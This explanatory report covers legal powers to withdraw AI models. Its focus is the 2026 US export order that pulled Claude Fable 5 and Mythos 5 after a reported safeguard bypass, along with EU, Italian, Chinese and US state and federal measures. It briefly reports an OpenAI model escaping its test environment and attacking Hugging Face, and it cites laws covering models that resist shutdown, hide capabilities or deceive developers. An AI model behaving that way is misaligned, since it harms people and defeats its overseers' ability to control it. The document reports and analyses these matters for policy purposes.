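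In June 2026 the FDA added the requirements for this type of software to its regulations in *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026). Companies must include a version history in the product's labelling and explain how they will tell users about changes. A hospital with a faulty version could then at least identify the previous one.

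The regulation does not limit plans to the four kinds of change that Caption Health proposed, so another company could ask the FDA to approve a rollback procedure in advance. The company would need to keep the previous version ready to install and regularly test it with the ultrasound machines hospitals currently use, which may be newer than that version.

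## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

The FDA can order the recall of a medical device, but in June 2026 no US agency had a similar power designed for general-purpose chatbots. Officials who wanted Anthropic to withdraw one that month used export law instead. The Commerce Department ordered the company to keep foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

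### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards against dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending software. Anyone who got past Fable 5's safeguards might therefore gain abilities that Anthropic had reserved for those partners.

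Before the order, the US government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to a person close to Anthropic cited in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

On Thursday 11 June, a day after Anthropic apologised for Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior officials about the model. Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards and used it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon invests in Anthropic and resells its models, so it stood to lose money if Fable 5 went offline, which makes the warning more credible. According to *A warning from Amazon* (Nolan, 2026), it was unclear whether Amazon had run the tests on its own initiative or at the government's request.

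Officials then held several calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argued that the bypass was narrow. White House adviser David Sacks later wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had not heard about a national security threat before then. Both accounts could be true, since Amodei could have refused a request that gave him very little time to consider it.

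The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern on Friday 12 June. By midnight Anthropic had disabled both models worldwide, according to R Street, a think tank that favours limited government. Detection had taken about two days, the decision one day and the shutdown less than seven hours. By comparison, California's DMV took 22 days to suspend Cruise's permits after one of the company's robotaxis dragged a pedestrian.

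### From foreign users to all users

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which American technology requires an export licence. It can impose this requirement on a single company through a private "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and needs no public consultation. BIS had often used such letters to restrict sales of advanced chips to China, but never to stop access to an AI model.

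Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting the two models to any country or releasing them to any "foreign person", a term that covers nearly everyone who is not a US citizen or permanent resident, as well as organisations incorporated abroad. The requirement also applied to releases inside the United States, because of a rule on *deemed exports*. If a company gives controlled technology to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco, the law treats this as an export to Canada. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* lists releasing the models to Anthropic's own foreign employees among the transactions covered.

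Americans could still lawfully use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to tell in real time which users were American. R Street pointed out that people open accounts with an email address, without stating their nationality. An IP address gives a rough location, which users can disguise, and it doesn't show whether a student in Boston is French or American.

With more time, Anthropic could have checked passports or approved whole organisations, similar to the short list of safety-critical customers that O'Brien and colleagues proposed. The government accepted a similar list two weeks after the shutdown. If Lutnick's first letter had included one, some of the organisations using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software could have continued.

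### Reasons and ways to appeal

The government did not publish the letter, and early accounts of its legal basis were partly guesswork. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) connected it with the power to restrict exports that may help develop weapons of mass destruction. Reporters then obtained copies. Lutnick had cited two other provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by a law firm:

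- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which allows a licence requirement if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

News reports differed on whether Lutnick had given a reason. Reuters reported that his letter noted a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Most likely, Lutnick named the type of risk the regulation requires but gave no facts to support it. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*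 (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a possible bypass.

In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call. According to S&P Global (2026), he did not claim that BIS had done its own analysis, and pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models.

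Anthropic could apply for a licence through the government's export website. Otherwise the restriction would last until BIS changed or withdrew it, and the published accounts mention no right to a hearing. By contrast, the law in *Mallen* guaranteed the suspended bank president a decision within about 90 days. The controls on Anthropic lasted only 18 days, but Lutnick set no end date and could have left them in place for much longer.

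The order was difficult to challenge in court because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from most of the court review that agencies usually face. But Legion LegalTech, a California company that used Fable 5, sued on 23 June. It argued that the order went beyond what the Act allows, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic did not join the suit and kept negotiating. The government lifted the controls a week later, which probably left the court little to decide.

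### Is using a model an export?

The central legal question is what, if anything, Anthropic exports when someone abroad types a question and gets an answer. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguished three things that export controls might cover.

| Possible export | Whom a control would affect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign staff who handle them, and anyone who receives a copy | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
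| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who receive them | Harmless answers would stay outside the control |
| Any use of the running model | All foreign users | BIS had long treated remote use of software as outside export law |

The shutdown depended on the broadest of these readings. In three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had told companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet is not an export if they do not receive the underlying technology. Mayer Brown noted that these opinions were still on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to let BIS regulate remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the bureau did not yet have that power.

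The government could reply that using a model can give away its technology through *distillation*, in which a rival sends the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing the model to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the rules do not count giving a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model a deemed export, when the model stays on Anthropic's servers and the user never holds a copy.

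The order also covered far more people than its stated purpose required. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in listed countries such as China, Russia and Venezuela, but Anthropic had to cut off Canadians and Britons too. Mayer Brown thought public reports about the models' abilities gave the security concern some factual basis, but found no precedent for a worldwide restriction on these grounds.

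Some lawyers were more sympathetic to the government. Loveless argued in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that an advanced AI model is exactly what they are meant to govern. Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible. That seems fair for the weights, which are technology in the ordinary sense, but the case for controlling every conversation with the model is much weaker.

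As a more orderly option, Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could list models with certain technical abilities in a temporary category of controlled items. Every developer could then check whether its own model met the description, which it can't do when the restrictions are in a private letter to a competitor.

### Cloud resellers and customers

Anthropic also sold Fable 5 through cloud companies. Amazon's cloud business offered it through its Bedrock service and through a version of Anthropic's platform (AWS, 2026). After the order, Amazon told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to a notice copied by IsDown, a site that tracks outages. The programming site GitHub (2026) removed Fable 5 from its Copilot assistant the same day and kept the other Claude models.

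In 2025 Anthropic took two weeks to get one bug fix to all of Amazon's customers. Switching a model off is simpler, because nobody has to test a replacement on each platform. The weights had stayed with Anthropic and its cloud partners, so probably almost no copies remained in public use.

The disruption was worse for customers' own programs. Running sessions failed, and new requests went to another model without notice, according to The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026). Automatic substitution keeps a service running, but a business may not realise that it is now using a model it has never tested.

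The web host Netlify runs a gateway that its customers' programs use to call AI models. On the morning of 13 June, it reported that requests to Fable 5 were failing. It marked the incident as resolved two days later (Pingoru, *AI Gateway*, 2026), although Fable 5 stayed offline until July. Presumably Netlify had nothing left to fix, but "resolved" could easily mislead a customer waiting for the model.

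Legion LegalTech makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers. Its developers include Canadians working from Canada, and it told the court that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). "Existential" is probably an exaggeration, since Anthropic's older models still worked. But a small company that had rebuilt its product around Fable 5 would have had to rebuild it again without knowing whether or when the model would return.

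The shutdown also interrupted safety work at the UK's AI Security Institute, which lost access to the models while it was evaluating them. Rozenshtein warned that controls on the weights could keep Anthropic's foreign researchers from using the models they needed to repair. Reuters reported that over 80 security specialists and managers, some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions in an open letter on 14 June.

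### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic repeated Amazon's tests on less capable models. Its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small, inexpensive Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration code. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had not given access to any ability unique to Mythos.

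If these results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep this ability from attackers, because they could use another model. But Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching that conclusion, and its account became less reassuring over time. On 12 June it described "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and did not mention the demonstration code, which it disclosed on 30 June. Anthropic itself classifies writing such code as a high-risk activity that Fable 5's filters should block.

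The tests also don't show how much further a skilled attacker could have gone with the same technique. *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (mjtsai, 2026) quotes a post in which Sacks argued that Fable is simply Mythos with guardrails, so if the guardrails fail, people who should not have Mythos's abilities can use them. That is a reasonable worry about any version whose safety depends on a filter. However, a filter can have a small gap without failing completely, and Anthropic said no tester had found a *universal* bypass, one that unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviour.

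During the shutdown, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. In a very small share of cases the model may still give some information, but Anthropic says it is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The filter may offer less protection than the percentage suggests, because an attacker can try again. If 1% of attempts succeeded and each was independent, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, though monitoring might well catch them first.

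The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many. When this happens, the user sees a notice and gets an answer, usually a weaker one, from the older Opus 4.8.

According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is useful outside support, though reported by the company. It also weakens the case for the order, because it is unclear why the model had to go offline at once if the old safeguards were already that strong.

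### The terms of return

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to an approved list of organisations and their foreign employees. The list had more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Anthropic's own foreign staff could also use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 stayed restricted. Mythos 5 returned first despite having fewer safeguards, which is less surprising given that the government knew who would be using it.

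Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Also on 26 June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, though it had received no export order.

Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. The letter cited Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, to disclose malicious use of the two models, and to work with the government on how it releases current and future models. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

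These terms resemble a doctor's probation, except that a medical board usually publishes its findings and the conditions. On 18 June, two Republican and two Democratic members of Congress had asked Lutnick what criteria would decide the models' return and who would apply them (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Axios reported eight days later that it was still unclear how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns. Several of the final promises concerned future models, so fixing the reported fault was evidently not the only condition.

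Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own website and products on 1 July. The company promised to restore it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as quickly as possible. Anthropic still needed to agree with the government on wider access to Mythos 5.

### The argument over the order

The administration presented the order as a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate. It may also have had unpublished evidence. Nolan cited unnamed sources who said officials suspected that a group linked to China had already used the bypass. If that was true, waiting for a full review could have been dangerous. But the reports did not give the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access with it.

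Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models. Amodei had called for such a power in an essay two days before the order. But the company objected to the process, which it thought should be transparent, fair, and based on a statute and technical facts. It also warned that if every narrow bypass of a model's safeguards justified a recall, no developer could release an advanced model, since all known safeguards can be bypassed in this way.

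That argument is a persuasive objection to a general rule, but it is weaker in the first few days after someone reports a fault, when nobody yet knows whether the fault is narrow. The June order took effect at once, like an emergency suspension of a doctor, but unlike the suspension, it did not have to be followed by a prompt hearing. Members of Congress later proposed a separate "kill switch" law after an incident with an OpenAI model.

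Many critics thought export law was the wrong tool even if the danger was real. R Street argued that such controls work for physical goods, which inspectors can trace by serial number, but that an American could lawfully ask Fable 5 a question and forward the answer abroad. Reddie (2026) similarly argued in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the law controls transfers of things, while Anthropic keeps the model and sells access to what it can do. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, feared that laboratories would now tell the government less about their models, and companies that expect such an order do have a reason to keep quiet about faults.

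Critics also asked why only Anthropic had received an order. An official told Axios that no other model on the market was as capable as Mythos. That gap could justify treating Mythos 5 differently, but it would not justify the concern about this bypass if weaker models could do the same things without a bypass.

Anthropic was already in conflict with the administration. Earlier in the year it had refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk". In August a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the export order. The ruling does not prove a connection, but it makes the suspicion understandable,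 and a published standard would have helped to address it.

Others blamed Anthropic. The AI researcher Yann LeCun wrote that Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering" had led to the order, according to *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026). Adam Thierer of R Street agreed that the company had encouraged far-reaching controls, but called the order a significant escalation in the politicisation of AI. Anthropic's warnings probably made officials quicker to act. But the company had also called for testing by qualified third parties and protection against arbitrary decisions, and it got neither.

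### A scale for the severity of a bypass

The two sides had no agreed way to rate how serious the bypass was. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale scores each bypass of a model's cybersecurity safeguards on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts, with severe consequences |
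| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | A trusted researcher keeps it confidential | It is already public |

The scores add up to one of five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if it seems too low, for instance when a fix will take a long time, but they cannot lower it. A bypass with zero capability gain goes straight to level 0, whatever its other scores would have been.

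Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model discover the flaw just before then, when no other tool could, would have scored highly for capability gain. The same bypass would score zero today because any scanner can find Log4Shell.

Anthropic said that several less capable models could match everything Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5, which would put the bypass at level 0. Officials who disagreed would at least have had a specific claim to dispute, and could have run the same tests on the same models.

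The comparison with existing tools makes sense for deciding whether to withdraw one model, because a withdrawal achieves little if attackers can switch to another. It is more troubling when applied across the industry. As the weakest available models improve, the same bypass gets a lower score even if it does as much damage, and each developer can cite the others' models in its defence. A regulator would also need to assess the combined danger from all such models.

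*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes a different scale, scored by government agencies rather than developers. CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported bypass and try it on other companies' models. They would judge how many kinds of request it works for, how dangerous the results are, how many people could use it, and whether it works in a single exchange, a long conversation or a long autonomous task. The government would then choose a matching response, from a patch or identity checks to cutting off public access.

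Anthropic's own plan is vaguer about the response. It commits the company to start deploying preliminary mitigations immediately in the most severe cases, but does not specify when it would take a model offline. On 30 June Anthropic said it was creating a round-the-clock team to monitor the main channels for reporting bypasses. It also launched a programme for researchers to submit them. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* says the programme pays nothing but lets researchers publish their findings after coordinating the timing. It describes the programme as unusually open but calls for similar ones for other dangers, such as biological weapons.

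### Foreign users' dependence on American models

Allied governments had no vote in Washington's decision and no warning that gave them time to plan. The MP Al Carns said British hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and said that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned against relying too much on American providers.

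The United States has the same worry about its own suppliers. A week before the order, the administration said in a memorandum that no company should be able to disable an AI system that the US military depends on. Hendrix pointed out that the government had now made Anthropic do this to US allies.

The shutdown did limited practical damage, since it lasted less than three weeks and older Claude models remained available. It may have a larger effect on what foreign governments buy. A hospital in Lyon, for example, can protect itself against an ordinary fault by keeping a second American model in reserve, but it could lose both if the US government issued a similar order to each developer. An open model on the hospital's own computers would keep working, though its developer could not recall it if it turned out to be dangerous.

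## Laws and bills that let an authority order a withdrawal

US officials had to adapt export law to take Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026. The European Union already had a law with withdrawal powers written for AI, and members of Congress proposed several bills with such powers in the months after the shutdown. Italy had earlier imposed the first national shutdown of a major chatbot under a personal data law.

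### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Ten days earlier, a bug had shown some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training on it and did not check users' ages. The authority's president issued the order under an urgent procedure, before OpenAI could respond. If OpenAI had ignored the order, the Garante could have fined the company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

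OpenAI blocked visitors from Italy almost immediately. On 11 April the Garante listed the changes OpenAI had to make to end the ban, most of them due by 30 April. OpenAI published a clearer explanation of its data use, let people object to training on their data and asked users to confirm their age. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, about four weeks after the order.

OpenAI knew within two weeks what it had to do to restore ChatGPT in Italy, whereas in 2026 Anthropic's terms for return stayed unclear until its withdrawal was nearly over. Italy's order left some access open. Italians could still reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network, and Microsoft's Bing, which used an OpenAI model, kept working. The agreed changes concerned notices, forms and age checks, so the model itself returned largely unchanged.

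Data protection law worked here because the faults involved personal data. The Garante was able to use it again against DeepSeek in 2025 for the same reason. The law would be little help against a model that explains how to make a nerve agent, since the answer need not involve anyone's personal data.

### Duties and orders under the EU AI Act

The AI Act covers a wider range of harms. Suppose a company sells French cities a program that ranks emergency calls, and version 4 gives some heart attack calls a low priority. The Act classifies such programs as high-risk.

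A withdrawal would keep version 4 from new cities, and a recall would also cover the copies already in use. Article 3 defines both terms for an "AI system", a product such as the call-ranking program. The definitions do not mention general-purpose models, although Article 93 lets the European Commission ask for the recall of one. Presumably a company would comply by cutting off its customers' access, but the Act does not specify this.

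Article 20 requires the company to act as soon as it has reason to think that version 4 breaks the Act's requirements. It can repair, withdraw, disable or recall the program, as appropriate. If the program endangers people, the company must also investigate the cause immediately and inform the authorities. Article 26 requires a city that suspects such a danger to stop using the program and report it. This may be the fastest part of the procedure, because the city doesn't have to wait for the company to agree.

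If someone dies because of a misranked call, Article 73 requires the company to report the death within 10 days of learning of it. The limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and 15 days for most other serious incidents. The authority must then take appropriate measures within seven days. While investigating, the company must tell the authority before altering the program in a way that could hide the cause. A company that rolls back at once should therefore keep an exact copy of the faulty version. Companies report most incidents involving medical devices, such as the chest X-ray program, under the EU's separate device law.

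A national authority can order a withdrawal or recall under Article 79. It must first have sufficient reason to think that a system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights, and then evaluate the system. If it finds a breach of the Act, it gives the company up to 15 working days to repair, withdraw or recall the system. If the company fails to do so, the authority can itself restrict or remove the system.

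The company normally gets at least 10 working days to respond before an order. If the authority used both periods in full, five weeks would pass after its evaluation, for which the Act sets no deadline. In urgent cases, the authority can act first and hear the company afterwards.

A national decision under Article 79 can also be extended across the EU. The authority informs the other member states and the Commission, which normally have three months to object. If none of them objects, the other countries must take similar measures; otherwise, the Commission decides. Article 82 lets the authority require a company to remove the risk from a system that follows all the rules but is still dangerous.

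### The Commission's power over general-purpose models

National authorities supervise products, while the European Commission supervises general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude. Its AI Office can test a model and demand documents about it. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can then ask the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

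The Act calls these measures requests, but the Commission can fine a company that refuses. For a developer with €100 billion in annual turnover, the fine could reach €3 billion.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask for risk reduction only if it has evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, roughly a large-scale danger from the most capable models. Oddly, the clause on withdrawal and recall, which are more severe measures, has no such condition. Any measure must still be necessary and appropriate, and EU law requires it to be proportionate, so in practice the Commission would need strong evidence for a recall.

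Before making a request, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the case. The process could be quick if the developer cooperates, but the Act sets no deadline for the dialogue or for the evaluation before it.

| Provision | Trigger and evidence | Time limit | Right to be heard | Maximum penalty |
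|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 20, correction by the company | Reason to think a high-risk system breaks the Act | Immediately | Not needed, since the company acts itself | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Article 73, incident report | Proven or reasonably likely link to a serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | Not needed for a report | Set by each country |
| Article 79, national order | Evaluation that finds a breach and a risk | Up to 15 working days for the company to comply | At least 10 working days, or afterwards if urgent | Set by each country, up to €35 million or 7% for a banned practice |
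| Article 93, Commission request | Need for the measure, normally shown by an evaluation | None | Yes, as under Article 79 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

The percentages refer to worldwide turnover, and for large companies the higher of the two amounts applies.

### What applies in December 2026

Much of this is not yet in force. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed to postpone the high-risk rules. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as ranking emergency calls, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. Article 20 will not apply until those dates. Article 73 has little to apply to before then, because the rules that define a high-risk system are also postponed.

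The powers in Articles 79 and 93 have applied since 2 August 2026. For now, a national authority would mostly have to base an order on the Act's bans or its transparency rules. The May agreement added a ban, due to apply from 2 December, on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. The ban would have suited the Grok case in January, when the Commission had to rely on the Digital Services Act.

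Article 93 is also harder to use against older models. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the Act, so the Commission could hardly demand changes to GPT-4o today for failing to comply.

No authority seems to have announced a withdrawal or recall under either article by early December 2026, but four months is too short to judge the powers. The Commission would probably also be cautious about a first recall, because a developer could challenge it in the EU's courts and millions of people might lose a tool they use at work.

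### Suspension orders in China

Since August 2023, China's rules for public generative AI services have required a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it and report it to the authorities. The provider must also correct the model, for example through further training. If a provider breaks the rules and refuses to make corrections, or if the case is serious, regulators can suspend its service. The rules don't require a minimum level of harm or a judge's approval for a suspension.

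The duty to correct the model is useful, because deleting one bad answer leaves the fault in the model. But the rules also ban content that incites people to subvert state power, so an authority could use the same kind of order to stop a model from helping someone build a bomb or from criticising the government.

### State reporting laws in the United States

California and New York have laws about the most advanced models, but neither state's law lets an official order a model taken offline. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering them, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These include deaths or injuries after someone steals a model's weights or a developer loses control of it,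 and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Large developers must also publish safety frameworks and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version legislators passed in 2025 would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's.

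These laws can help authorities detect problems sooner, but someone else must then decide to act. California's 15-day reporting deadline is long for software. OpenAI released and rolled back a flattering version of GPT-4o in about five days, although a state would not have received a report about flattery anyway.

### The FRONTIER Act

In Congress, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a national system of reports, audits and emergency orders. News reports differ on whether their bill includes a power to halt a model. *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International, 2026) reported that it does. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), which described audits and transparency reports, and *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) did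 not mention such a power.

Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary must first find an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must come from the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

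The Secretary can issue a provisional order before completing that finding. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. If the Secretary served such an order on 1 March, the dates would run as follows:

- The company could request a hearing until 11 March.
- If it waited until that day, the Secretary would have until 10 April to hold the hearing and decide.
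- The provisional order would lapse by 15 April.
- A final order issued that day would lapse on 14 July, unless the Secretary renewed it on a new finding.

At the hearing, the Secretary must share the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. Every order must state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary has 14 days to answer a company's request to lift it. Anthropic had none of these guarantees in June 2026.

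The weak point is that a judge cannot review a provisional order until a final order has replaced it, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional, which a company can make at any time. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so a provisional order of the same length would have ended before any ordinary court review. The Secretary of Commerce, who signed the June letter, would also decide the outcome of the hearing, although a designated officer could conduct it.

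The FRONTIER Act handles successor versions better than a licence for a single version would, because an order also covers models made by fine-tuning, quantizing or merging the suspended one, and later models trained largely on its outputs. But the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and others who knowingly act with them. That would include a cloud company reselling the model, but probably not an unrelated person who had downloaded the weights years before.

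The bill exempts information that people can easily find elsewhere, but does not count another AI model as a source. Anthropic's main defence of Fable 5, that Kimi K2.7 gives the same answer, would therefore not be enough for this exemption. The company could still argue that any help a rival offers everyone is already "publicly available", a phrase from the bill's definition of weapons assistance.

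According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, the largest developers would have to hire licensed independent evaluators, who must refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. Developers would also have 72 hours to report critical incidents. Trahan's office says these federal rules would replace closely related state rules, including those in SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

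Section 8 would become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That seems intended to prevent a repeat of the Fable 5 order. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk of foreign military use in his letter, and a future administration could argue that this is a different reason from imminent catastrophic risk.

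LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page showed the bill, H.R. 9925, pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a different bill on the same day, 23 July. The bill came days after news that an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

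The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require the largest AI companies to be able to cut off users, stop a model from running and shut it down. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the bill, told Roll Call that no current law guarantees that companies can do this. The government would also consider requiring a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", a phrase that closely matches O'Brien and colleagues' work from 2023. The listed measures include slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities and moving users to an earlier version. This is the only one of the bills to mention rollback.

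The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any proportionate action after determining that a covered incident had occurred. Covered incidents include unintended conduct by a model that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. They also include cases where a model interferes with a shutdown, hides its capabilities from monitoring, or pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

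The last of these is very broad if read literally, since a coding agent that deletes the wrong files might be pursuing an unintended goal. But the bill requires an incident, not just a risk, and excludes structured testing, so it leaves out cases where officials might most want to act. When Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, they caused no known deaths or damage, and Fable 5 did not resist a shutdown, so the bill would probably not have authorised the June order.

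Even the Hugging Face attack might be excluded under the testing exception, because it began during an internal evaluation. OpenAI's critics could reply that the exception stopped applying once the model left the controlled environment.

A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but must obey it in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and a failure to answer counts as a refusal. The company can also go directly to a federal appeals court within 60 days. This lets it reach a judge earlier than it could under the FRONTIER Act, but the bill sets no expiry date for an order and no terms for the model's return.

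When a model is under an order, the company must preserve its weights and usage records, tell users how the order affects them and confirm that it has complied. The Secretary must verify compliance, for example by inspecting the company's site. A company may not notice an incident right away, and it has 15 days to report one after learning of it. Unless someone else reports the incident sooner, the Secretary might not use the emergency power until two weeks after the emergency begins.

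Republican senator John Kennedy planned to introduce an AI kill switch bill on 16 September. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that Congress had no timetable for a vote on it or on two other senators' AI proposals.

### The Senate draft and Anthropic's proposal

Senate leaders were meanwhile negotiating their own bill. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that developers would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary might also be able to demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps.

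The negotiators of the Senate bill had not published a text by mid-September, so it was unclear whether a power to block a release would also cover models already in use (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). They also disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Senator Maria Cantwell wanted scientists at the national laboratories to do it.

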